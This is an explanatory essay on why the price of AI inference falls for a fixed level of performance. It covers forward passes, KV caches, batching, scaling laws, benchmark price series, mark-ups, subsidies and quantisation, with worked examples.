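# Why AI inference gets cheaper, and how that relates to progress in capability

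## The cost of running a model and the meaning of progress

Training creates an AI model, and inference is running the trained model to produce answers. Since 2023, the price of an answer of a given quality has fallen roughly tenfold each year, while the companies that build the most capable models have spent more and more on each new one.

### What happens when a model answers

The models here are large language models, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. They handle text in tokens, which are usually a few letters or a short word. The software splits a question into tokens and runs them together through all the model's layers, which produces a list of probabilities for the next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

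Each run through the layers is a forward pass, and an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 of them. According to *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026), this procedure takes time, because no pass can start before the previous token exists, and it also uses memory. The system stores intermediate results for each earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again at every step. Engineers call this store the KV cache, and it grows with every token. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online engineering textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the example of a 13-billion-parameter model. The KV cache for a single conversation of 8,192 tokens takes 6.7 gigabytes, compared with 26 for the model itself.

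The arithmetic is easier to count. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put a forward pass at about two operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 200 billion operations for each token. (Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and then only that fraction counts.)

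Training uses the same forward pass on text that already exists. The model predicts every next token in a passage in parallel, and a backward pass then calculates how to adjust each weight to improve the predictions. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so Kaplan and colleagues count six operations per parameter per training token. Training the 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to generate 30 trillion tokens of answers. The developer pays for the training run once and for inference every time someone queries the model. By 2025, the cumulative cost of inference had become comparable to the initial training cost, and in some cases larger, according to *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025).

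### From operations to a price

Four factors multiply together to give the price of a task, meaning one question or job:

**price per task = tokens per task × computation per token × cost of a unit of computation × the seller's mark-up**

This is true by definition, and it is useful because different people and events change each factor. Suppose a task takes 50,000 tokens on the 100-billion-parameter model, which requires 10¹⁶ operations. Suppose also that a chip rents for $2 an hour and sustains 280 trillion operations a second, or about 10¹⁸ an hour. The task uses a hundredth of an hour on the chip, so the computation costs 2 cents. If the seller charges twice its cost, the price is 4 cents.

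| Change | Tokens per task | Operations per token | Cost per quintillion operations | Mark-up | Price per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50,000 | 200 billion | $2 | 2× | 4 cents |
| Shorter answers | 25,000 | 200 billion | $2 | 2× | 2 cents |
| Smaller model | 50,000 | 100 billion | $2 | 2× | 2 cents |
| Cheaper or busier chips | 50,000 | 200 billion | $1 | 2× | 2 cents |
| Sale at cost | 50,000 | 200 billion | $2 | 1× | 2 cents |

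The customer sees the price halve in each of the last four rows, even though the last row involves no technical change. Modest changes also compound. If every factor falls by 44%, the price falls tenfold.

The $2 rent and the doubling are realistic, at least for models that anyone may download and host. Erdil assumed a $2 rent for a widely used Nvidia chip and found that hosting companies charged less than about twice the implied cost of running two such models.

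The third factor covers more than rent, because a chip can spend much of its hour waiting. Every forward pass requires it to fetch the model's weights from memory, whether the pass serves one user or a hundred. In Erdil's simplest case the chip time per token is the larger of two quantities:

**chip-seconds per token = max( pN / bB , 2N / C )**

Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the bytes the chip can fetch per second, C the operations it can perform per second, and b the number of requests it serves together. At one byte per parameter, on a chip that fetches 2 trillion bytes a second, the example model's weights take 50 milliseconds to fetch, and the arithmetic for one token takes 0.7 milliseconds. A user served alone takes up the full 50 milliseconds of fetching. When about 70 users share each pass, each user's share of the fetch time is no more than the arithmetic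 time, and adding more users saves nothing further. Reiner Pope, chief executive of the chip company MatX, said in Dwarkesh Patel's *Reiner Pope* (2026), a recorded blackboard lecture, that serving users one at a time can be a thousand times more expensive than serving them in large groups.

### Prices, costs and bills

Outsiders usually see the price a seller charges for a model but not what the seller spends to run it. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3, a model already on sale, by 80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts o3 model prices by 80% and launches o3-pro today* reported the cut alongside the much lower price of a Google model with similar performance. The price alone doesn't show whether serving o3 became five times cheaper or OpenAI accepted less profit. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol in September 2026 at half its predecessor's promotional price, it said that better caching and inference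 had lowered the cost of serving, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI expands GPT-6 lineup with cheaper Sol and Luna models*. That explanation is plausible, but a seller's own account is weaker evidence than a measurement.

The price of a token also differs from the bill for a finished job, which analysts call the cost per task because it is a cost to the buyer. This is the price per task in the identity, and it depends heavily on how many tokens a model uses. *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of software that chooses a model for each request, reports that one small model cost 29% more per query than a model with a higher list price, because it split the same text into about twice as many input tokens and produced longer output. Models that generate hidden reasoning before the visible answer widen the gap between token price and task cost. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), hidden reasoning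 accounted for a median of 94.7% of spending on generated tokens across runs.

Tokens also differ in price. A chip can process a long prompt in one pass but must generate an answer piece by piece, and sellers generally charge several times more for output than for input. They give a large discount on cached input, which is text the system has already processed. A count of tokens can therefore be a poor guide to spending. In coding jobs at low reasoning effort, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that output made up 3.6% of the tokens but 53.6% of the bill, while cached input made up 90% of the tokens and 27% of the bill.

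The price per token and the cost per task can therefore change by different amounts, whether prices rise or fall. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 at 2.5 times the token price of GPT-5.6 Sol. On the general test suite of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), its cost per task was only about 60% higher, and on coding about 15% higher, because it used fewer tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, lists input and output prices for GPT-6 Astra's successor that are 20% lower ($8 and $40 per million tokens). It also reports a higher score on one test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, and the price cut explains only a small part of that saving.

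These comparisons mean little unless the quality of the work stays the same. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) puts the cost of one kind of data-analysis task at $8.46 on GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 on GLM, a Chinese model. That is a difference of about 150 times, but the two models do not perform equally well. The price of fixed performance accounts for such differences by tracking the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given benchmark score at a given date. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated it by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the token price at the time. They found that it fell several-fold a year, while the price of running the newest and best models rose.

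### Capability and efficiency

Capability is what a model can do, regardless of cost. Efficiency is how much useful output the model produces per unit of computation on tasks it can already do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies this distinction to AI research, defining capability as the share of research tasks that AI can perform and efficiency as research output per unit of inference computation on those tasks. If a model always fails at a task, halving its price allows twice as many attempts for the same money, but they all still fail. Tadepalli illustrates this with human researchers. Standard growth models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible.

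In practice, the distinction between lower cost and greater capability is less clear. Benchmark scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the computation spent on an answer, as Gundlach and colleagues note, so a cheaper model can reason for longer on the same budget and solve some problems that it used to miss. More efficient training makes the distinction even less clear. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) defines algorithmic efficiency by the computation needed to train or run a model at a given level of performance. It cites the example of AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, whose performance took 97.7% less computation to match in 2019 than in 2012 because of better methods. A developer who can train last year's model for a fraction of its original cost can save the difference, or turn the efficiency gain into a capability gain by spending the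 original amount on a better model.

### Scaling laws and diminishing returns

Scaling laws describe how much better a model gets when its developer spends more on training. They are formulas fitted to many training runs of different sizes, and they usually track the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in text it was not trained on. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss was proportional to training computation raised to the power −0.05, given a sensible choice of model size and enough data. Later fits give other numbers, but this early one is a simple example.

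Ten raised to the power −0.05 is 0.89, so ten times the computation removes about 11% of the remaining error. If a $1 million training run leaves an error of 100, a $10 million run brings it to 89, a $100 million run to 79, and a $1 billion run to 71. The first step removes about 11 points for an extra $9 million and the second just under 10 for an extra $90 million, so each dollar in the second step removes about an eleventh as much error. Spending therefore has diminishing returns, meaning that each additional dollar reduces the error less than the one before. Halving the error takes roughly a million times the computation.

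The 11% is much less certain than the shape of the curve. Some error is irreducible, since nobody can predict every next word, and the usual formula adds a floor:

**L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)**

L is the loss, C is the computation, L∞ is the floor, and A and α are constants fitted to the data. Only the part of the loss above the floor, the reducible loss, shrinks with scale. Kaplan and colleagues fitted no floor and so treated the whole loss as reducible. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), from the same year, estimated floors for images and video but could not find a meaningful one for language. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving out the floor can make α look less than half its true size. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists published values of α for language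 from about 0.05 without a floor to 0.154 with one. At 0.154, ten times the computation removes 30% of the reducible loss. That paper's own data fit best with two slopes, a steep one for small runs and a shallow one of 0.032 for large runs, where ten times the computation removes only 7%.

Loss also doesn't directly measure usefulness. Henighan and colleagues retrained image-generating models to classify images, and found that classification kept improving with model size even where the original loss had nearly stopped falling. They concluded that the last small reductions in loss may carry much of the meaning. So models can keep getting more capable as the loss curve flattens, and what people will pay for them can increase even more.

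### Altman's three observations

In February 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published a short essay, *Three Observations*, that joins these pieces into an argument for spending more. It makes three claims:

1. The intelligence of a model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly training computation, data and inference computation.
2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and lower prices lead to much more use.
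3. The social and economic value of linear increases in intelligence is "super-exponential", so Altman sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

The logarithm describes diminishing returns. Each equal step up in intelligence requires the developer to multiply resources by the same factor, much as each tenfold increase in the worked example removed a similar number of points (11, then 10, then 9). Dario Amodei, who heads the rival developer Anthropic, describes returns in similar terms. But "intelligence" has no agreed unit, so whether the claim holds depends a good deal on the scale used to measure it.

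As evidence for the tenfold yearly fall, Altman cites the price per token, which dropped about 150-fold from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024. A steady tenfold fall each year would give a drop of about 30-fold over 18 months, so his example is much steeper than the rule. The price per token also includes the seller's mark-up and doesn't account for how many tokens a task requires.

The case for investment rests on the third claim. If each step up in intelligence costs ten times as much as the last and is also worth ten times as much, a dollar of spending earns the same return at every scale. If each step is worth only three times as much, spending eventually exceeds the value it produces. If value grows super-exponentially, each step multiplies it by more than the last step did, so the return on a dollar eventually rises with scale even though each dollar buys less improvement. Altman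 offers no measurement of value to support this claim. He heads a company that needs investors to believe all three claims, which is a reason to test them but not a reason to think they are false.

Testing them raises three questions. The first is whether cheaper inference and greater capability come from the same research. The same ideas may contribute to both, or the work that makes last year's performance cheap may do little for next year's best model. The second is why spending keeps rising when each extra dollar buys less. Altman attributes this to the value of the gains, but competition between developers or hopes of future profit could produce the same spending. The third is how growth in computing capacity, the stock of chips, power and data centres that a developer can use, affects the pace of improvement. More capacity allows larger training runs, more experiments and more inference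 at once, and a record of steadily better models is not enough to determine which of these caused the improvement.

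## Price records for a fixed level of performance

Sellers publish prices per token, so anyone who wants the price of a fixed level of performance has to work it out. The usual method is to choose a benchmark score, find the cheapest model available at each date that reaches it, and fit a trend to those prices.

### Building a price series

In March 2025 Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, did this for six benchmarks. One of them was GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. The original GPT-4 scored 33% on it. The cheapest model with at least that score changed as follows:

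| Date | Cheapest model scoring 33% or more | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The price fell about 310-fold in 21 months, or 26-fold a year. Epoch AI reports 40-fold a year for the same series because it fits a line that starts at $53, above the actual first price, and ends at 8 cents, below the actual last one. Both figures are valid. They differ because the price fell unevenly, dropping twelvefold within a week when Claude 3 Haiku came out and barely moving after May 2024. The series also tracks the price of a low score, only slightly above the 25% or so that guessing gets on a test with four options.

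Across the six benchmarks, the declines ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. On Epoch AI's fitted prices, the slowest decline was for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, over 18 months. The fastest was for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, based on four prices over seven months, during which the price fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 to 12 cents. The 900-fold figure comes from extending the fitted line to a full year, and Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

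Stanford's *AI Index 2025* gives another widely quoted figure, a 280-fold fall in the price of GPT-3.5-level performance in about two years, which PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* repeats. The figure uses the same starting and ending prices ($20 and 7 cents) as one of Epoch AI's series, so it adds no independent evidence.

### Price per token and price per task

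All these series track the price per token. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token as an old one but needs five times as many tokens to reach the same score, the series show a tenfold fall when the price of the task has only halved. This became a serious problem after late 2024, when developers began selling reasoning models, which generate many tokens before they answer.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol and colleagues, 2025) measures the expected cost of one correct answer, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. If an attempt costs 1 cent and one in four succeeds, a correct answer costs 4 cents. This cost fell 24.5-fold per year on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but only 3.2-fold per year on the harder AIME 2024. Erol and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to new models. Techniques for getting more out of an existing model, such as asking it several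 times and taking the majority answer, rarely improved results enough to justify their cost.

Gundlach and colleagues, who multiplied token counts by token prices, built the largest of these datasets. They took the cheapest available prices from archived copies of the Artificial Analysis website between April 2024 and November 2025. For GPQA Diamond they had 138 prices for 93 models. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, they had only 21 prices for 19 models. They then fitted one equation to each benchmark:

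**log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t**

The price is the cost of running the whole benchmark, t is time in years, and the logit of the score is the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. The coefficient β₂ measures how fast the price changes at a given score. For example, a value of −1.67 means the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. This approach uses models at every score, so it doesn't depend on one chosen threshold.

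In their main analysis, Gundlach and colleagues dropped any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one. The remaining models form the Pareto frontier, from which buyers who care only about price and score would choose. Among these models, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified. With every model included, the declines were 3.8-fold, 7-fold and 1.6-fold.

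Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their results are so much lower than the top of Epoch AI's range: they count tokens, they have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, and their data start in 2024, after what may have been an unusually rapid early period. The last reason is weak, because Epoch AI's steepest declines happened between May 2024 and February 2025, within the period Gundlach's data cover. The sparse data behind those declines and the missing token counts explain the difference better.

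Gundlach and colleagues also asked how fast scores rise at a fixed price. Among frontier models on GPQA Diamond, the odds of a right answer rose 3.7-fold a year when they ignored price, and about twofold when they held it constant. Starting from 50%, a score would reach 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. So about half of the measured progress on science questions came with higher prices. Holding price constant made much less difference in mathematics and software. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers improved those skills through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers during training and doesn't directly make each answer more expensive.

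### Cost per question since 2023

A reasoning model has no single cost per question, because users can let it write more to get a higher score. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only when models could use 10 million tokens or more. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

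A price series therefore needs a curve of cost against score for each model. For example, a model might score 60% at 1 cent a question, 70% at 4 cents and 75% at 15 cents. A researcher who records only its best result will treat it as a 15-cent model and miss that it can score 60% for 1 cent. With these curves, the price of a 60% score at any date is the lowest cost at which any available model reaches it.

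In *The plunging price of thought*, written for Epoch AI, Emberson and Roodman (2026) worked out what each benchmark score costs and counted the tokens that models consume. The Portuguese technology site Pplware lists their five benchmarks in *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*: GPQA Diamond, the mock AIME, the research-level mathematics test FrontierMath, chess puzzles and puzzles from a "mystery game". On average, the price of a given score fell 47% a quarter. At that rate, it falls about 13-fold in a year.

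The rate of decline varied less between benchmarks than in Epoch AI's earlier study. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the report, put the decline at 39–43% a quarter for the games (7- to 10-fold a year) and 50–52% for mathematics (16- to 19-fold). The price of DNA sequencing, the fastest-falling of the technologies they compare, fell 1.84-fold a year between 2001 and 2025, so it took about four years to fall as far as the price of AI performance falls in one. That comparison is loose, as Emberson and Roodman admit, because it compares a constructed price for a changing mix of services with market prices for more uniform products. The AI data also cover only three years. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the figures for earlier years were extrapolated from this trend and from outside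 research.

Roodman and Bye illustrate the trend by comparing two models. They write that OpenAI released o3 on 31 January 2025, that it could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question, and that GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well just under 18 months later for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall. (The 75% is on a scale where guessing counts as zero, so it means 81.25% of answers were correct.) But 31 January was the release date of o3-mini, a smaller model, and o3 itself came out in April. Pplware's account of the full report gives the same date for o3 as Roodman and Bye, as does Tabarrok (2026) in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*.

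If the 30 cents is the cost of o3, the price fell over about 15 months, and the yearly rate is around 200-fold rather than 100-fold. If it is the cost of o3-mini, only the model's name is wrong, not the date. The average of 13-fold a year doesn't depend on this one example. The example is far from typical, because at the average rate the price would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months.

More generally, developers may train models to do well on the tests that researchers use, a practice known as benchmaxxing. A small model trained on GPQA-style questions might match a large one on the test but do worse on practical tasks. Emberson and Roodman acknowledge the risk, and Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* argues that it can't explain the whole price decline. The games offer a partial check because developers have less commercial reason to train on chess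 puzzles than on mathematics. The price of a given score on the games still fell at least 7-fold a year. Training for the tests may explain some of the gap between games and mathematics, but real progress in mathematical reasoning would produce the same gap.

The price of a score also differs from the price of finished work. The series gives the price for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, which few real customers do. A reader of Roodman and Bye's summary added that real jobs include retries, checking and human sign-off. If a job needs $1 of AI and $9 of human review, a tenfold fall in the AI price lowers the total from $10 to $9.10.

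### The slowing of the decline with age

Prices fall by an average of 47% a quarter, but they fall fastest when a capability is new. According to Roodman and Bye, the price of a given score falls 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it and 32% a quarter two years later. Compounded over a year, the first rate makes the score 75 times cheaper and the second makes it 4.7 times cheaper. If the rate slows evenly in between, a new capability gets about 37 times cheaper in its first year and about 9 times cheaper in its second.

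The older studies also show some signs that prices fall fastest soon after a performance level is first reached. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. They couldn't tell whether this difference came from the difficulty of the scores or how recently they were first reached, since the high scores were also the newest. Epoch AI's 900-fold figure covers the first seven months after GPT-4o set a new level, when a steep fall is most likely.

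Estimates also disagree partly because studies follow scores of different ages. A study that follows mostly new scores will find a faster decline than one that follows old ones. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by the software company CatalystNeuro, estimates that a given score on the Artificial Analysis index costs a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier, and that the decline is accelerating. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* puts the decline at about 73-fold a year for the same index. The overall decline can accelerate from year to year even as the decline for each capability slows, if newer capabilities start with steeper falls than older ones did.

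Roodman and Bye suggest that a company with a new capability can briefly charge a premium, which rivals then compete away. Emberson and Roodman did not test this, and the slowing was clear in only three of their five benchmarks. A simpler possible explanation is that the first model to reach a record score is often large and running at full effort, because its developer was trying to set a record rather than save money. Almost any later model that reaches the score will do it more cheaply. Losing the premium would reduce the mark-up, while improving on a wasteful first attempt would reduce the computation per task. Only the second is a technical saving, and a price series can't separate the two.

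### Splitting the decline into mark-ups, hardware and algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues tried to make that separation using open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that any hosting company can run them. Hosts of the same model compete mainly on price, so the lowest price should be close to the cost of serving the model.

On GPQA Diamond, the price of a fixed level of performance fell 5.3-fold a year overall. The same equation gives 4.6-fold for open-weight models alone. Dividing 5.3 by 4.6 gives 1.15, the estimated effect of shrinking mark-ups. Gundlach and colleagues then divide 4.6 by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware, which leaves 3.2. They interpret this as algorithmic progress, meaning that better methods and data let a model reach the same score with less computation. The same steps work for mathematics, but SWE-bench Verified has too few open-weight models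 to apply them.

| Benchmark | Total yearly fall | Shrinking mark-ups | Cheaper hardware | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× | 1.15× | 1.43× | 3.2× |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× | 2.5× | 1.43× | 3.3× |

The factors in each row multiply to give the total. The remainder is the largest factor in both cases, and the two remainders are very close. Some growth models of AI progress use a figure like this as an input, so its reliability matters.

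There is a small problem with the hardware factor of 1.43. Gundlach and colleagues took it from an estimate by Robi Rahman, which they read as a 30% yearly fall in cost (1/0.7 = 1.43). But according to the title of Rahman's work, performance per dollar improves by around 30% a year, which would make the factor 1.30 and raise the remainders to about 3.5 and 3.6.

The mark-up factor is less convincing. A host charges the same for a token whether the question is about chemistry or algebra, so shrinking mark-ups should lower both prices by similar amounts, but the estimates are 1.15 for GPQA Diamond and 2.5 for mathematics. Different models are on the frontier for each test, and some of the gap is probably noise. But closed models may also have improved faster than open ones at mathematics, in which case the method counts technical progress as competition. The evidence of competition is better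 for GPQA Diamond scores of 40–60%, where the price of closed models dropped suddenly and the price of open ones did not.

The statistical uncertainty is large too. The 90% confidence interval for the remainder runs from 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and from 1.4 to 7.9 in mathematics. These estimates are based on 35 prices for GPQA Diamond and 30 for mathematics, over 19 months. Some prices are for the same model at different dates, but the equation treats them as independent observations, so the true intervals are probably wider. On SWE-bench Verified, the interval for the overall decline includes the possibility of no decline.

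The choice of models matters even more. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models, not just frontier ones, the remainder for science was 0.85, so hardware-adjusted prices at a given score rose slightly. For mathematics it was 1.9. They argue that many developers aim for speed or for skills these tests don't measure, so a model can look inefficient on GPQA Diamond and still be a good product. That is reasonable, but it means the threefold figure is an estimate for the best models on a particular test, not for the industry.

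In an earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues avoided the hardware problem by comparing the prices of old and new models on a single date in 2025, when hosts were running all of them on current chips. For open models, one regression gave a price decline of 3- to 4-fold for each later year of release, while following the cheapest model in each score band gave about 12-fold. They concluded that efficiency improves by between 3- and 10-fold a year. The estimate of three is therefore at the low end of what the same team had found with similar data.

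Both analyses assume that the cheapest price of an open model is close to its cost. The essay *Observations about LLM inference pricing* cites a case that casts doubt on this. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer and one of the cheapest hosts of its own models, reported theoretical revenue of $562,027 a day and a profit equal to 545% of its costs. That implies a price about 6.5 times the cost, although the revenue figure assumes that DeepSeek charged the more expensive model's rate for all use and gave no discounts.

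A high mark-up doesn't distort the price trend as long as it stays constant. But if hosts had cut their prices from 6.5 times their costs to exactly their costs over the 19 months of the study, that alone would have lowered prices about 3.2-fold a year, as much as the entire remainder. The whole market probably didn't do this, and Erdil found hosts charging less than about twice the implied cost for two open models. Still, a smaller fall in mark-ups could account for a good part of the threefold figure.

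Even if it were measured perfectly, the remainder would combine several kinds of change. Gundlach and colleagues' earlier analysis divides them into changes that reduce the number of active parameters needed for a given score and changes that make each parameter cheaper to run. The first group includes distillation and overtraining, and because of them, cheaper inference does not necessarily mean better research. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. When the larger model is a closed frontier model, some of the small model's quality comes from another company's spending on training. In overtraining, a developer trains a small model on more data than would minimize the computation used in training. This uses more computation once in order to use less on every answer, and MIRI notes that developers now do it consistently. Either method can cut the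 price of an answer by two-thirds without anyone learning how to build an equally good model with a third of the total computation.

### The price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna

OpenAI's price cuts in July 2026 gave outsiders an unusually good chance to compare a change in price with a seller's account of its costs. The initial price of Luna, the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens (Willison, *26th June 2026*, 2026). On 30 July, three weeks after launch, OpenAI cut this by 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20. It cut the price of Terra, the mid-range model, by 20% and left the price of Sol, the most powerful one, unchanged (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026).

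OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presents the cuts as efficiency savings that the company is passing on to customers. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), published a day earlier, describes improvements to the models and to how the company runs them. OpenAI had set Sol to work on its own serving software. Sol found steps in the forward pass that the system could compute in advance, skip or run in parallel, according to a passage that Willison quotes in *30th July 2026* (2026).

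The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* reports that better chip software lowered serving costs by 20%. It also reports that speculative decoding, in which a procedure that needs little compute drafts several tokens for the model to check at once, improved token generation by more than 15%. If the two savings are separate and both apply fully to Luna, they reduce the cost of a token by about 30%. That would justify a price cut from $1 to 70 cents, but OpenAI cut the price to 20 cents.

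OpenAI may have made further savings on Luna that it hasn't quantified. It may also have launched Luna with a large mark-up, or decided to accept less profit. Both Axios and The Decoder point to competition from cheap Chinese models, which would put more pressure on a small model than on a flagship. OpenAI also treated the three models differently, which suggests a commercial decision. It had made Sol cheaper to run as well, but gave Sol's customers faster service and no discount.

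The next price cut makes a large initial mark-up more plausible. In September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Luna at 10 cents for input and 50 cents for output. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reports that the company again credited better inference and caching. In under three months, the price of OpenAI's smallest current model had fallen tenfold for input and twelvefold for output, while the model had improved. Serving costs may have fallen that fast, but the published savings are far too small to explain the drop in price.

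The July cut also shows how much one pricing decision can change a price series. OpenAI said that a task costing a dollar on the leading models of a year earlier now cost about 6 cents on Luna, a 17-fold fall. The same task would have cost about 30 cents at Luna's launch price, a little over a threefold fall.

The cut probably contributed to Epoch AI's o3 example too. At the launch price, $0.0004 buys at most 67 output tokens, and that leaves nothing for reading the question. At the reduced price it buys up to 333, a more plausible amount for a difficult science problem. If Emberson and Roodman used the reduced price, this one cut accounts for a factor of five in their 725-fold fall.

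### Sales below cost

Luna's history suggests that the mark-up shrank, but a price can also fall because the seller is losing money. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils H. Lehr objected that investors allow AI companies to run large losses, so part of the decline may be a subsidy to users. Lehr expected the curve to be much flatter if it included those losses.

A subsidy makes prices fall faster only while it grows, and it would have to grow implausibly fast to explain most of the decline. If serving costs had not fallen at all and sellers had started out charging exactly what they spent, then after three years of 13-fold annual declines they would be charging about 1/2,200 of their costs and losing about $2,200 for every dollar of revenue. Hosts of open-weight models also have no frontier model to promote and less reason to lose money on each customer, yet the prices that Gundlach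 and colleagues recorded for the best open models still fell more than fourfold a year.

Subsidies could more easily distort a single year. A seller that goes from breaking even to charging half its costs doubles the measured decline for that year, and a later return to profit would reverse the effect. Whether a seller is subsidizing its prices depends on its margin on serving customers, which some developers have disclosed. Total company losses are a poor guide because they include the cost of training new models.

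## Measured savings in serving the same model

Measurements of serving systems reflect the cost of running a model more closely than price records do, because they don't include a mark-up. Examples are how many tokens a set of chips produces per second and how much memory a conversation uses.

### Memory and batching

Text generation is limited more by how fast a chip can read its memory than by how fast it can do arithmetic. Batching serves many users in the same pass, so the chip fetches the model's weights once for all of them. In Erdil's simplest case, a model with 100 billion parameters gains from batching until about 70 users share each pass.

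That case leaves out the KV cache. All users share the same weights, but each conversation has its own cache, and the chip must fetch that too for every new token. With the cache included, the formula becomes:

**chip-seconds per token = max( pN / bB + K / B , 2N / C )**

K is the size of one conversation's cache in bytes, and the other symbols are as before. Adding users (a larger b) shrinks the first term but doesn't change K / B. Suppose the cache takes 100 kilobytes per token and the chip has 180 gigabytes of memory, 100 of which hold the weights.

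| Conversation | Cache per user | Users per pass | Weights, per token | Cache, per token | Chip time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens, one user | 1 GB | 1 | 50 ms | 0.5 ms | 50.5 ms |
| 10,000 tokens, full chip | 1 GB | 80 | 0.6 ms | 0.5 ms | 1.1 ms |
| 100,000 tokens, full chip | 10 GB | 8 | 6.3 ms | 5 ms | 11.3 ms |
| 100,000 tokens, cache compressed tenfold | 1 GB | 80 | 0.6 ms | 0.5 ms | 1.1 ms |

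Batching makes the short conversation 45 times cheaper. It does much less for the long one, because a large cache takes longer to fetch and leaves room for fewer users to share the weights. Compressing the cache tenfold makes it faster to fetch and leaves room for more users.

Batching also slows each user down. With 80 users, a pass takes 90 milliseconds, so each user gets 11 tokens a second instead of 20. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a hypothetical example in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*. The same hardware might produce 1,000 tokens a second shared among 100 slow users or 250 for a single fast one, which makes the fast user's tokens four times as expensive. Claimed savings therefore mean little without the per-user speed at which they were measured.

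Reading a prompt is different. The tokens already exist, so one fetch of the weights serves thousands of them, and arithmetic sets the limit.

### Fewer bits per number

Storing each weight in fewer bits reduces the amount of data the chip has to fetch. Developers long used 16 bits, and many now use 8 or 4. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so small groups of numbers share a scale factor that spreads those values over the range the group needs.

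Rounding this coarse can damage a model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese developer's V4 models, describes a late stage of training that simulates the rounding so that the weights adapt to it. DeepSeek used 4-bit storage for most of the weights and for part of the attention step, in which the model draws on earlier tokens. Halving the precision of one selection procedure in that step doubled the procedure's speed, and it still picked 99.7% of the right entries. The 4-bit weights save memory but don't yet speed up the arithmetic, because current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek estimates that future chips could do the mixed multiplication a third more efficiently.

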